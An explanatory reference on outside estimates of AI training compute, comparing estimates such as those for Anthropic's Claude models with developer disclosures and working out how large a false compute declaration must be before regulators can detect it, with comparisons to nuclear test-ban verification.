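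Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP each. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish adds that some took much less and that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The total estimated from spending is compatible with Anthropic's statement if several models shared it, or if one model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a few small ones took the rest. Vladimir_Nesov replies in the thread that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26.

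### What capacity can rule out

Calculating an upper limit from a developer's capacity requires a maximum length for the run, which economic limits on training time put at roughly nine months. At 50% of the 8-bit peak, a developer would need about 4,300 H100-equivalents to perform 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in that time. A developer shown to have had access to no more than 2,000, including rented ones, almost certainly stayed below that threshold. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take only about 430, few enough that a developer could rent them without attracting much attention.

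The limit can't clear any of the leading developers in the table above, because each has hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents or more.

A developer's total capacity can't establish a minimum for one model's training compute either. For that, an analyst needs evidence that particular machines trained that model for a known period.

Epoch had evidence of this kind for GPT-4.5. It linked the training run to a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and used satellite images and another group's estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. A run of 90 to 165 days with 16-bit arithmetic and 15–35% utilisation gives a central estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with an error of about a factor of 2.4. That error is much smaller than the factor of 4.5 in the general case, but the range of about 6 × 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^26 still includes California's threshold of 10^26. Denain and Wu chose 15–35%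 for Nvidia's H800, which has slower connections than the H100, so OpenAI's utilisation may have been higher. If it was 35%, the whole range would be above the threshold.

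## How far off have outside estimates been?

The error range for GPT-4.5, like most of those discussed so far, was calculated, so it will be wrong if the analyst misjudged how uncertain an input is. The most direct check is to compare estimates with figures that developers later disclose, but developers disclose so little that few estimates can be checked this way. In the most important recent case, a statement by Anthropic in December 2026 suggests that outsiders' estimates were too high.

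### The accuracy that estimators claim

Epoch AI gives the estimates in its model database one of three confidence grades, each of which stands for a 90% range:

| Grade | Error at 90% confidence | Range for an estimate of 10^26 FLOP | Half of estimates should be within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | Factor of 1.6 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 | Factor of 2.6 |
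| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 | Factor of 4.1 |

The last column assumes log-normal errors. A Speculative estimate could easily be off by a factor of 10 or 20, but about half should be within a factor of 4.1 of the true value.

Epoch grades an estimate Confident if the developer reported the figure or if Epoch could calculate it without assumptions. In an example from Epoch's guide, adding up the layers of the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, gives 210 million parameters. The paper reports 213 million. Epoch also gives this grade when it knows the chips, the number format and the length of a run but has to assume the utilisation.

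More ambiguity lowers the grade to Likely. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one Nvidia V100 chip. They didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's special circuits for matrix arithmetic, which could change the total by a factor of 4. Estimates graded Speculative rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for things the developer never reported. Epoch grades its GPT-4 estimate Speculative because it comes from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

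Epoch grades each estimate according to what information is missing, so the grade is a prediction of the error. The estimate for Beam that assumed 40% utilisation would have been graded Confident, but it fell just outside the range for that grade. One in ten Confident estimates is expected to fall outside it.

Each entry also has a single grade for training compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on whichever is most uncertain. A model with a well-supported compute figure can therefore have a poor grade because Epoch had to guess its dataset size.

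Bachler and his co-authors warn that estimates graded Speculative can be off by a factor of 30. An error that large matters little on their chart, where training compute rises from about a thousand FLOP in 1950 to more than 10^24. Each gridline marks a thousandfold increase, so a factor of 30 covers about half the distance between two lines.

Ritchie found that almost every leading model of the past year lacks even a Speculative estimate. Even very accurate estimates of other models would therefore not show how accurately anyone could estimate the leading models of 2026.

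### Anthropic's statement

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish posted on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many considerably less. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this would help competitors, but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret.

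Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. McCandlish's statement doesn't contradict this, since the projection covers all developers and Anthropic could have trained only one or two of the ten. A fair test of outside estimates needs an earlier estimate for a particular model.

Vladimir Nesov, who posts compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, had made one. Replying there to backslashN, Nesov recalled guessing that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, about as much as 50,000 H100s could perform. A three-month run at 40% of peak speed gives this total:

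50,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × (90 × 86,400) × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The number of chips came partly from Anthropic's announcement in December 2024 that the data centres Amazon was building for it would have five times the computing power used to train its current generation of leading models. Nesov took the planned data centres to be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, and a fifth of that is 50,000. But Anthropic had not said which models it meant.

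Nesov had also estimated the size of the model. With 650 billion active parameters, its running costs seemed to fit its price and Anthropic's reported profit margins. At 120 training tokens per active parameter, the usual formula gives nearly the same total as the chips:

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

If the Opus 4 models are among those that took less than 10^26 FLOP, both calculations were too high by a factor of at least 3. After the statement, Nesov supposed that pretraining had taken a quarter of the earlier figure, and looked for assumptions that would fit:

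| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Computing power used | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilisation when serving users | 60–70% | 40% |
| Resulting pretraining compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | About 7 × 10^25 FLOP |

Halving the number of chips and switching to 16-bit arithmetic each halve the total. Nesov's last change, which has nothing to do with training, was to assume that Anthropic's chips run less efficiently when they serve users. This was the only way to keep the smaller model consistent with Anthropic's reported profit margin, because a smaller model costs less to run and would have earned a higher margin at the same price.

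Other changes to the assumptions would also explain the discrepancy. If Anthropic did use 50,000 H100s and 8-bit arithmetic but achieved only 17% utilisation, as DeepSeek did with V3, three months of training would have taken 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and two months about 9 × 10^25. An outsider can't tell from McCandlish's statement which explanation is right.

The earlier agreement between the chip-based and price-based estimates was therefore weak evidence. Each relied on several assumptions that nobody outside Anthropic could check, and other plausible values for those assumptions could have given a total one-quarter as large in both cases.

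Nesov's new figure could still be too high. McCandlish gave only an upper limit, and "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 5 × 10^25 or 10^25. If Opus 4 took 10^25 FLOP, the original guess was 30 times too high, which is at the edge of what Epoch allows for a Speculative estimate.

### What the statement leaves open

Anthropic has not listed the models that stayed below 10^26 FLOP. The first Opus 4 models came out in 2025, so the statement doesn't directly cover them, though later versions may share their pretraining. Nesov thinks the statement probably covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. This is partly a guess, since Opus 4.5 also came out in 2025.

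Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. Anthropic sells small models as well as large ones, and each counts once. If it released twelve models in 2026, the statement would be true as long as seven of them used less than 10^26 FLOP.

The article on loss curves that Anthropic's Kaplan published the same day is weak evidence in the same direction. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. It would be odd to describe this as a future possibility if all of Anthropic's strongest models had already stayed below that level.

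The total also depends on what Anthropic counted. The figure includes reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI points out that distillation, synthetic data and reward models (models that score another model's answers during training) can also take significant compute. Current rules often leave these out, it adds. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining was 90–99% of training compute, so the choice of what else to count mattered much less than it does now. Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained some Opus models partly by distillation from Mythos. If so, an Opus model could have taken less than 10^26 FLOP while Mythos took more.

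Repeated pretraining can also cause confusion. Nesov infers from loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic that both companies probably continue pretraining existing models instead of always starting again. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, then adds 2 × 10^25 for a second version and another 2 × 10^25 for a third. The third version took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total, which is above California's threshold, but the developer would report 2 × 10^25 if it counted only the latest addition.

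Some of the difference from Nesov's estimate could come from the units used. Nesov counted 8-bit operations and notes that the type of operation behind Anthropic's figure is unclear. Under the European Commission's rules, 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations count in full, because the format doesn't matter. Converting them to the equivalent in 16-bit chip time would give 1.5 × 10^26.

Anthropic also had reasons to publicise a low figure. It had supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. The low figure supports that argument by showing that capable models can fall below the current threshold, and it also makes Anthropic look unusually efficient. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals but admits that it can't see their data.

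These motives don't make the statement false. Anthropic is asking for a lower threshold even though McCandlish expects it to affect the company more than most other developers. Some regulators can also compare the statement with what Anthropic has reported to them. The EU requires a compute figure for every model above 10^25 FLOP, and Ritchie counts a handful of regulators among the few outsiders who know how much compute developers use. But Anthropic supplies that figure too, so a match would offer some reassurance that the company had been consistent, but it wouldn't be an independent measurement.

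### How people reacted

Most of the discussion has been about what the statement means for policy. backslashN called it very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One example was Plan A, a proposal to make advances in training methods public during a pause in AI development. Publishing them would be safe only if inspectors monitored every group of machines large enough to use them. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

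This is more serious the further the capable models are below 10^26 FLOP. At 20% of the 8-bit peak, a three-month run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is about the size of the smallest facility satellites can reliably detect, according to the more optimistic of the two published limits.

Nesov was less alarmed, because the most dangerous capabilities may need the largest models. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. The objection is reasonable, but it relies on another guess, since Anthropic has not disclosed Fable 5's compute.

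McCandlish concluded instead that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much it speeds up AI research. In McCandlish's view, a 10^26 FLOP threshold alone would have missed the model involved in an incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic had corrected a similar overestimate in 2025. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of a new generation of models trained with about 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic contacted him to say that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces the correction.

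The cost is more useful to an outsider than the 2026 statement. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, and 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million as before, Claude 3.7 took between 1.4 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Mollick's figure was about 3 to 7 times too high. This conversion could be off, since Anthropic may have paid a different price for compute or left some stages of training out of the cost. Claude 3.7 may also share its pretraining with Claude 3.5, and if so, the estimate depends on whether the cost includes that original run.

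Anthropic also told Mollick that its future models would be much bigger. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, which would take Claude from 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2025 to 1.25 × 10^26 a year later. An outsider who believed Anthropic and knew that growth rate could easily have concluded that Claude would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Anthropic's largest models may well have been much bigger, as it had said, but training compute for most of its 2026 models evidently grew less than fivefold a year.

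### Estimates beside disclosures

The two Claude cases concern training compute itself. Disclosures from Amazon and Nvidia allow a similar check on estimates of chip numbers:

| Quantity | Estimate | Disclosure | Estimate ÷ disclosure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, training compute | About 10^26 FLOP (Mollick) | Below 10^26 FLOP; the cost suggests 1.4–3.6 × 10^25 | About 3–7 | Assigning the model to a generation |
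| Opus 4 series, training compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP (Nesov) | Below 10^26 FLOP, if the statement applies | More than 3 | Chips, length of run and price |
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips | 2.5 million (Epoch) | 1.4 million | 1.8 | Satellite images and company statements |
| Amazon's Trainium2 chips | 1.4 million (Morgan Stanley and SemiAnalysis combined) | 1.4 million | 1.0 | Packaging allocations and earlier production |
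| Nvidia's Blackwell chips, excluding China | 2.54 million (Epoch) | 3 million | 0.85 | Revenue divided by price |

The chip estimates were all within a factor of 2, and Epoch's estimate of site power at Abilene was even closer. The estimates of training compute were less accurate, as expected from the earlier calculations, because even someone with the correct chip count must guess what share of the chips the run used, how long it lasted and what utilisation it achieved.

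Both estimates of training compute were too high, but that isn't much evidence of a general bias. If outsiders were equally likely to guess too high or too low, both estimates would be too high a quarter of the time. The two cases also aren't independent, since both concern Anthropic. If the company is as efficient as McCandlish believes, outsiders would repeatedly overestimate its compute but not its competitors'.

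The cases may also be a biased sample, because Anthropic chose which figures to correct. A developer has more reason to deny that a model crossed a well-known regulatory threshold than to announce that an outsider's estimate was too low. Public corrections could therefore mostly involve overestimates even if underestimates were just as common.

Even so, outsiders could be making the same mistake about several developers. Analysts borrow assumptions from one another about chips, utilisation and tokens per parameter. Faster progress in training methods would make every estimate based on performance too high, and such progress may explain the acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Leaving out reinforcement learning would make estimates too low.

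This evidence is not enough to test Epoch's grades. Nesov's and Mollick's figures were not graded Epoch estimates, and neither came with a range. Even with graded estimates, a useful test would need many more disclosures. If 90% ranges are correct, about two out of twenty true values should fall outside them, and the chance of five or more doing so is only about 4%. An analyst could therefore detect badly overconfident ranges with twenty disclosures, provided the cases were independent and the developers hadn't chosen which ones to reveal.

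Nesov has nevertheless applied the fourfold reduction for Opus 4 to Anthropic's next frontier model. Anthropic has delayed pretraining that model, and Nesov now expects the run to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, down from 6 × 10^27 in 8-bit. The reduction makes sense if Nesov had been wrong about the number format and the share of chips that Anthropic gives to one run, because those errors would affect both estimates. If Opus 4 was simply a smaller model than its price suggested, the old forecast might have been closer.

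## How false must a declaration be before an outside estimate reveals it?

Nesov's estimate for Opus 4 was probably at least three times too high, and there is no sign that Anthropic had misreported anything. An investigator who treated every gap between an estimate and a declaration as evidence of lying would accuse truthful developers. A statistical test can set how large a gap must be before it counts as evidence, and the same arithmetic shows how large an understatement could be and still usually go undetected. The calculations below are original to this reference and use Epoch AI's published error ranges and the ranges worked out earlier for closed models.

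### Setting up the test

Assume for now that the estimate has no bias, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low, and that its errors are log-normal. If its 90% range extends a factor of k in each direction, then 5% of such estimates are too high by more than a factor of k, and another 5% are too low by more than that.

The investigator flags a declaration when the estimate is more than k times the declared figure. A truthful declaration is flagged only if the estimate is more than k times too high, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. Estimates that are too low never cause false alarms, because the investigator is checking only for understatement.

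Now suppose k is 3 and a developer falsely declares 10^26 FLOP. The investigator flags the declaration if the estimate is above 3 × 10^26. If the developer really used 3 × 10^26, half of all possible estimates fall above that line, so the chance of a flag is 50%. For a 90% chance, the true figure must be high enough that only 10% of estimates fall below the line. With log-normal errors, 10% of estimates are too low by more than a factor of k^0.78, or 2.35 here. The true figure therefore has to be 3 × 2.35 ≈ 7.1 times the declared one. For any k, the required understatement is:

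k × k^0.78 = k^1.78

The exponent comes from the shape of the bell curve. Only 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average and 10% lie more than 1.282 below it, and 1.282 ÷ 1.645 is 0.78. If u is the true figure divided by the declared one, the general formula is:

chance of a flag = Φ(1.645 × (ln u ÷ ln k − 1))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations from the average. For a twofold understatement and k = 3, the expression in brackets is 0.63 − 1 = −0.37, which gives Φ(−0.61), or 27%.

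### What different estimates can detect

| Estimate | k | Understatement needed for a 90% chance of a flag | Chance of catching a twofold understatement | Fivefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of one site | 1.5 | 2.2 | 84% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| GPT-4.5, from its known cluster | 2.4 | 4.7 | 37% | 92% | Over 99% |
| Epoch grade Confident | 3 | 7.1 | 27% | 78% | 96% |
| Recent closed model, from size or performance | 6 | 24 | 16% | 43% | 68% |
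| Epoch grade Likely | 10 | 60 | 13% | 31% | 50% |
| Epoch grade Speculative | 31 | 450 | 9% | 19% | 29% |

The baseline for these percentages is 5%, the chance of flagging a truthful developer. With a Speculative estimate, a developer that declares half its training compute is less than twice as likely to be flagged as a truthful one. Even a tenfold understatement goes unflagged about 70% of the time.

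The first row, which uses Epoch AI's error range for site power, detects much smaller understatements because analysts can measure power more directly. If a company declared 100 MW of IT power for a site that had 220 MW, an investigator would catch it nine times in ten. But this tests only declared power, and if the investigator also has to guess what share of the machines trained the model and for how long, the error grows to a factor of 4.5. The company would then have to understate its training compute by a factor of about 14.5 to be caught as often.

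None of these estimates is useful for detecting small discrepancies. When k is 3, a developer whose true compute is 30% above its declared figure has an 11% chance of being flagged. The European Commission accepts a discrepancy of that size from an honest developer.

### A declaration just below the threshold

Suppose a developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP but declared 8 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. The declaration would understate the developer's training compute by a factor of 2.5.

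| Epoch grade | Estimate needed for a flag | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 39% |
| Likely | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | 16% |
| Speculative | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 11% |

An estimate equal to the true value, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would not cause a flag at any of the three grades, so the investigator catches this developer only if the estimate is too high.

A flag would not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, either. If a Confident estimate came out at 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, its range would start at 9 × 10^25. The declared figure would look doubtful, but the model could still be below the legal threshold of 10^26. To show that it had crossed, the investigator would need an estimate above 3 × 10^26, so that the whole range lay above the threshold. The chance of that is 27% for a Confident estimate and 13% for a Likely one.

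A developer far above a threshold is easier to expose because it has to understate its compute by more to appear below it. If it trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, it would have to declare less than a tenth of that to fall below California's threshold of 10^26, and a Confident estimate would show 96% of the time that the model had crossed the threshold. To get a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP below the European threshold of 10^25, a developer would have to declare less than a thirtieth of the total. A Confident estimate would almost always expose this, and a Likely one would expose it 78% of the time. But if the model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, leaving out a tenth of the total would be enough, and no outside estimate could detect that.

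Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by first deciding how much material matters. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear facilities, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. It can then set a target probability of detecting the diversion of that amount within a given time. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 defines a significant understatement of training compute. A regulator could work with a Confident estimate if it cared only about tenfold understatements, but would need a more precise one to detect twofold understatements.

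### When every estimate is too high

So far the errors have been random. Suppose instead that an estimator runs three times too high for every model, perhaps because it assumes older training methods and developers have since become three times as efficient. If the investigator doesn't know this and still flags at a factor of k, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to:

| Epoch grade | False-alarm rate with threefold bias |
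|---|---|
| Confident | 50% |
| Likely | 19% |
| Speculative | 13% |

The false-alarm rate rises most for the most precise grade, because the same bias is larger relative to its narrower range. The biased estimator would also catch 85% of twofold understatements at k = 3, instead of 27%, but an investigator with an unbiased estimator could get the same detection rate, and the same 50% false-alarm rate, by flagging every declaration below the estimate.

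An estimator biased low makes dishonest developers harder to catch. If an estimator with k = 3 gave estimates three times too low, it would almost never flag a truthful declaration, but its chance of catching a tenfold understatement would fall from 96% to 56%.

The Anthropic case shows how easily an upward bias could cause a false alarm. Suppose the original estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4, which Nesov revised in backslashN's thread, had carried a factor-of-3 range, and Anthropic had truthfully declared 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate would have been 4.3 times the declaration, well above the threshold for flagging it. If outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute, as McCandlish said according to IT之家, checking more Claude models would produce more false alarms.

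American officials made a similar mistake with Soviet nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, and American analysts judged Soviet compliance mainly from seismic waves. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × seismic magnitude − 4.95

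By the early 1980s the largest Soviet tests reached a magnitude of about 6.2, which the formula converts to about 630 kilotons, four times the limit. But the hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves, while the older, colder rock under the Soviet sites transmits it well. Evernden and Marsh calculate that an explosion at the main Soviet site registers about 0.45 magnitude units higher than the same explosion in Nevada. Subtracting 0.45 from 6.2 lowers the estimate to about 170 kilotons.

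In 1977 the American government accepted a correction of only 0.2, which still gives a yield of about 350 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh blame this inadequate correction for the Reagan administration's claims of Soviet cheating. Evernden was defending his own work, since he had helped discover the effect in the early 1970s. But seismic surface waves, which the deep rock hardly affects, also gave the lower yields. The remaining 20 kilotons above the limit could reflect slightly oversized tests or small errors in the formula.

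Analysts calibrate their methods for estimating training compute on developers that publish their figures, then apply those methods to developers that don't. If the developers that don't publish train their models differently, the estimates may be wrong, and more data from those that do publish won't reveal the error.

### How many flags would be correct

Even with no bias, a 5% false-alarm rate doesn't mean that 95% of flags are correct. The share also depends on how common false declarations are. Imagine 1,000 declarations, of which 5% are false by a factor of 10, and estimates with k = 10:

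| | Declarations | Chance of a flag | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Truthful | 950 | 5% | About 48 |

The investigator flags about 73 developers, but only about a third of them made false declarations. The other 25 false declarations go unnoticed. Among the developers that were not flagged, 2.7% made false declarations, compared with 5% of all developers, so passing the test is only mild evidence of honesty.

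The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the share of declarations that are false, which no one knows. If 1% of declarations were false, only 9% of flags would be correct, compared with 71% if 20% were false. If 5% were false, as before, but all of those were twofold understatements, about 12% of flags would be correct. With better estimates (k = 3 instead of 10), the investigator would catch nearly all the tenfold understatements, but half of the flags would still be wrong because the false-alarm rate would still be 5%. With k = 10 and a threefold upward bias, about one flag in six would be correct.

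A flag is stronger evidence of a false declaration when the estimate exceeds the declared figure by more. If we still assume that 5% of declarations are false by a factor of 10, a declaration has a 17% chance of being false when the estimate barely reaches ten times the declared figure, and a 75% chance when the estimate is 100 times that figure.

The number of false alarms also grows with the number of models tested. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will have exceeded 10^26 FLOP by 2030. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an investigator who tested 200 truthful declarations would expect ten false alarms. Those developers would have done nothing unusual, and each could reasonably complain if the regulator published its suspicion.

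According to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests did when analysts measured them the same way. If a country tests at exactly the limit, about half of its tests will appear to exceed it. The office cites statistical studies that found the overall pattern of Soviet tests consistent with compliance.

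### Grounds for a question, an inspection or a penalty

An investigator can reduce false alarms by requiring a larger gap, but will then miss more false declarations. In the next table, k is still 10, and the assumed share of declarations that are false by a factor of 10 is still 5%.

| False-alarm rate | Estimate must exceed declaration by | Chance of catching a tenfold understatement | Share of flags that are correct |
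|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 times | 79% | 17% |
| 5% | 10 times | 50% | 34% |
| 1% | 26 times | 25% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 76 times | 7% | 80% |

Which row of the table to use depends on what happens to a flagged developer. A truthful developer can easily answer a written question from its own records, so a regulator could reasonably ask one whenever the estimate is at least three times the declared figure, even though most of the developers it asks will be truthful. The answers could include chip-hours, token counts and a list of training stages, which give the investigator more to check than a single total.

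An inspection is more intrusive than a question because it takes up staff time and may expose training methods that a developer wants to keep from rivals. A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore seems more appropriate, though with k = 10 the investigator would then catch only a quarter of tenfold understatements. If the developer has already answered a question unsatisfactorily, a smaller gap between its declaration and the outside estimate could justify an inspection.

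A penalty should not rest on an outside estimate alone. Even in the strictest row, only 80% of flagged developers would have made false declarations, and 93% of the tenfold understatements would go undetected. The 80% figure would also be hard to defend in court, because it depends on an assumed share of false declarations that nobody has measured. The estimate should instead serve to justify a demand for records, which can then support or rule out a penalty.

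The dispute over Soviet tests suggests that governments may not keep these standards separate. In 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment says analysts often put the accuracy of the seismic estimates at a factor of 2, with 95% confidence. Under the test above, analysts would have had a 90% chance of flagging an explosion of about 420 kilotons, 2.8 times the limit. No estimate of training compute in the first table is that accurate. Even so, the Senate had declined to approve the treaty, partly over doubts about measuring Soviet yields.

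Investigators with equipment on site can gain confidence by repeating their measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current that feeds a chip and divides the record into short windows. Its monitoring rule never raises an alarm on a single suspicious window. One version of the test detected all 188 episodes of hidden training. It raised no false alarms while the chip was generating text and at most four while the chip was idle.

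Kimpson and colleagues found a similar benefit with a simulated power meter for a whole facility. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, they still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

Repetition works in these studies because much of the error changes from one recording to the next. Most of the error in an outside estimate of training compute stays the same. An analyst who guesses the wrong number format or training token count will make the same error however often they repeat the calculation.

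Testing several models from one developer helps only to the extent that the estimates' errors differ. Suppose a developer declares half the true compute for each of five models, and estimates with k = 3 have independent errors. The chance of at least one flag is 80%, compared with 23% for a truthful developer. If the five errors are identical, the chance is the same as for one model, 27%, compared with 5% for a truthful developer.

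### If large errors are more common than assumed

Very large errors may be more common than a log-normal distribution predicts. Epoch's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater building was 3 to 4 times too high because its analysts misidentified the type of cooling. If errors in site power were log-normal with the published range, an estimate would be at least 3 times too high only about once in 70,000 attempts, but such mistakes are obviously much more common.

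A rough way to allow for this is to replace the bell curve with a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a similar curve on which extreme values are more likely, scaled to keep the same 90% range. For k = 10, the understatement needed for a 90% chance of a flag falls only from 60-fold to 50-fold. At the strictest standard, however, the chance that an estimate is more than 76 times a truthful declaration rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the share of such flags that are correct falls from 80% to 24%. Restoring the 0.1% false-alarm rate would require an estimate more than 20,000 times the declared figure. Fat tails therefore make little difference to the decision to ask a question, but they greatly weaken the case for a penalty.

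### If the grades are wrong

The values of k in the first table are partly judgements, and Epoch AI defined its grades as 90% ranges only in a later revision of its documentation. If the true error of Confident estimates were a factor of 5 instead of 3, an investigator who flagged at 3 would have a false-alarm rate of 13%. To restore the 5% rate, the investigator would have to flag at 5, and would then have a 90% chance of detecting a false declaration only if it understated compute by a factor of more than 17.

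A truthful declaration for Beam would have been one of the false alarms, because the estimate that assumed 40% utilisation was 3.1 times the counted figure, just enough to flag it.

The grades can also overstate the uncertainty in training compute, because each one reflects a model's least certain figure. An investigator should therefore work out k for the compute figure itself instead of relying on the model's grade.

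### If cheats choose where to hide

The test assumes that the estimate's error doesn't depend on whether the developer is lying, but a developer planning a false declaration would look for places where outsiders see least. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes undeclared work on machines the inspectors know about from work on machines they have never found. An estimate that starts from a list of known sites completely misses work on undiscovered machines, so its stated range doesn't apply.

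A developer can also omit a stage of training that the outside estimate omits. Suppose it uses 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and another 10^26 for reinforcement learning, but declares only the first amount. If the outside estimate covers only pretraining, the chance of a flag is 5%, the same as for a truthful developer. A more precise estimate of pretraining wouldn't help. The IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion of nuclear material includes an equivalent method, passing off the missing material as part of the normal discrepancy between records and measurements.

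The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a country could not exploit random error, because it could not predict whether a particular test would appear larger or smaller than it was. This argument is weaker for training compute, because analysts often publish their estimates and a developer, knowing the true figure, can see the error. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^26 FLOP and sees a published estimate of 2 × 10^26 with a factor-of-3 range. It can declare 7 × 10^25, knowing that a flag requires an estimate above 2.1 × 10^26. According to the first table, an understatement that large should be flagged more than 90% of the time, but here the chance is zero unless the estimate changes. A regulator could prevent this by keeping its own estimate confidential until the developer has declared its figure.

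In small training experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective way to hide training from the power meter required 93–267% more compute to reach the same loss. Training a model to refuse obscure questions, which would make it look smaller on a memory test, would probably take much less extra compute. An investigator should therefore trust a low estimate less when the developer could have caused it with little extra compute.

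## What would make outside estimates good enough?

If an outside estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10, an investigator has a 90% chance of flagging a developer's declaration only if it understates training compute by a factor of about 60 or more. Analysts could reduce that uncertainty by combining several estimates, calibrating their methods on a model whose training compute they know, or getting limited access to the developer's sites and records.

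### Combining several estimates

To combine estimates, an analyst averages their logarithms, so that one very high figure doesn't dominate. If n estimates each have a factor-of-k error and the errors are independent, the error of the average is a factor of:

k^(1/√n)

Averaging three estimates with independent factor-of-10 errors reduces the error to a factor of 10^(1/√3), or about 3.8. An understatement of training compute would then have a 90% chance of being flagged at about 11-fold, rather than 60-fold.

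Averaging helps less if the estimates share an assumption, because they then tend to be wrong in the same direction. Correlation measures this on a scale from 0, for unrelated errors, to 1, for identical ones. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of ρ, the error of the average is a factor of:

k^√((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

With a correlation of 0.5, three estimates average to a factor of 6.6, and the developer would still have to understate its compute about 28-fold. Adding more estimates can't bring the error below a factor of 5.1:

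| Estimates with factor-of-10 errors | Error if independent | Error if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited | 1 (no error) | 5.1 |

American seismologists improved their estimates of a nuclear explosion's yield, the energy it releases, by combining several methods. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) gives the accuracy of three methods at the Nevada test site, at 95% confidence. Estimates from waves that travel through the Earth's interior were accurate to within a factor of 1.45, those from waves trapped in the crust to within 1.74, and those from surface waves to within 2.13. A weighted average of the three was accurate to within a factor of 1.33, as expected if their errors were independent.

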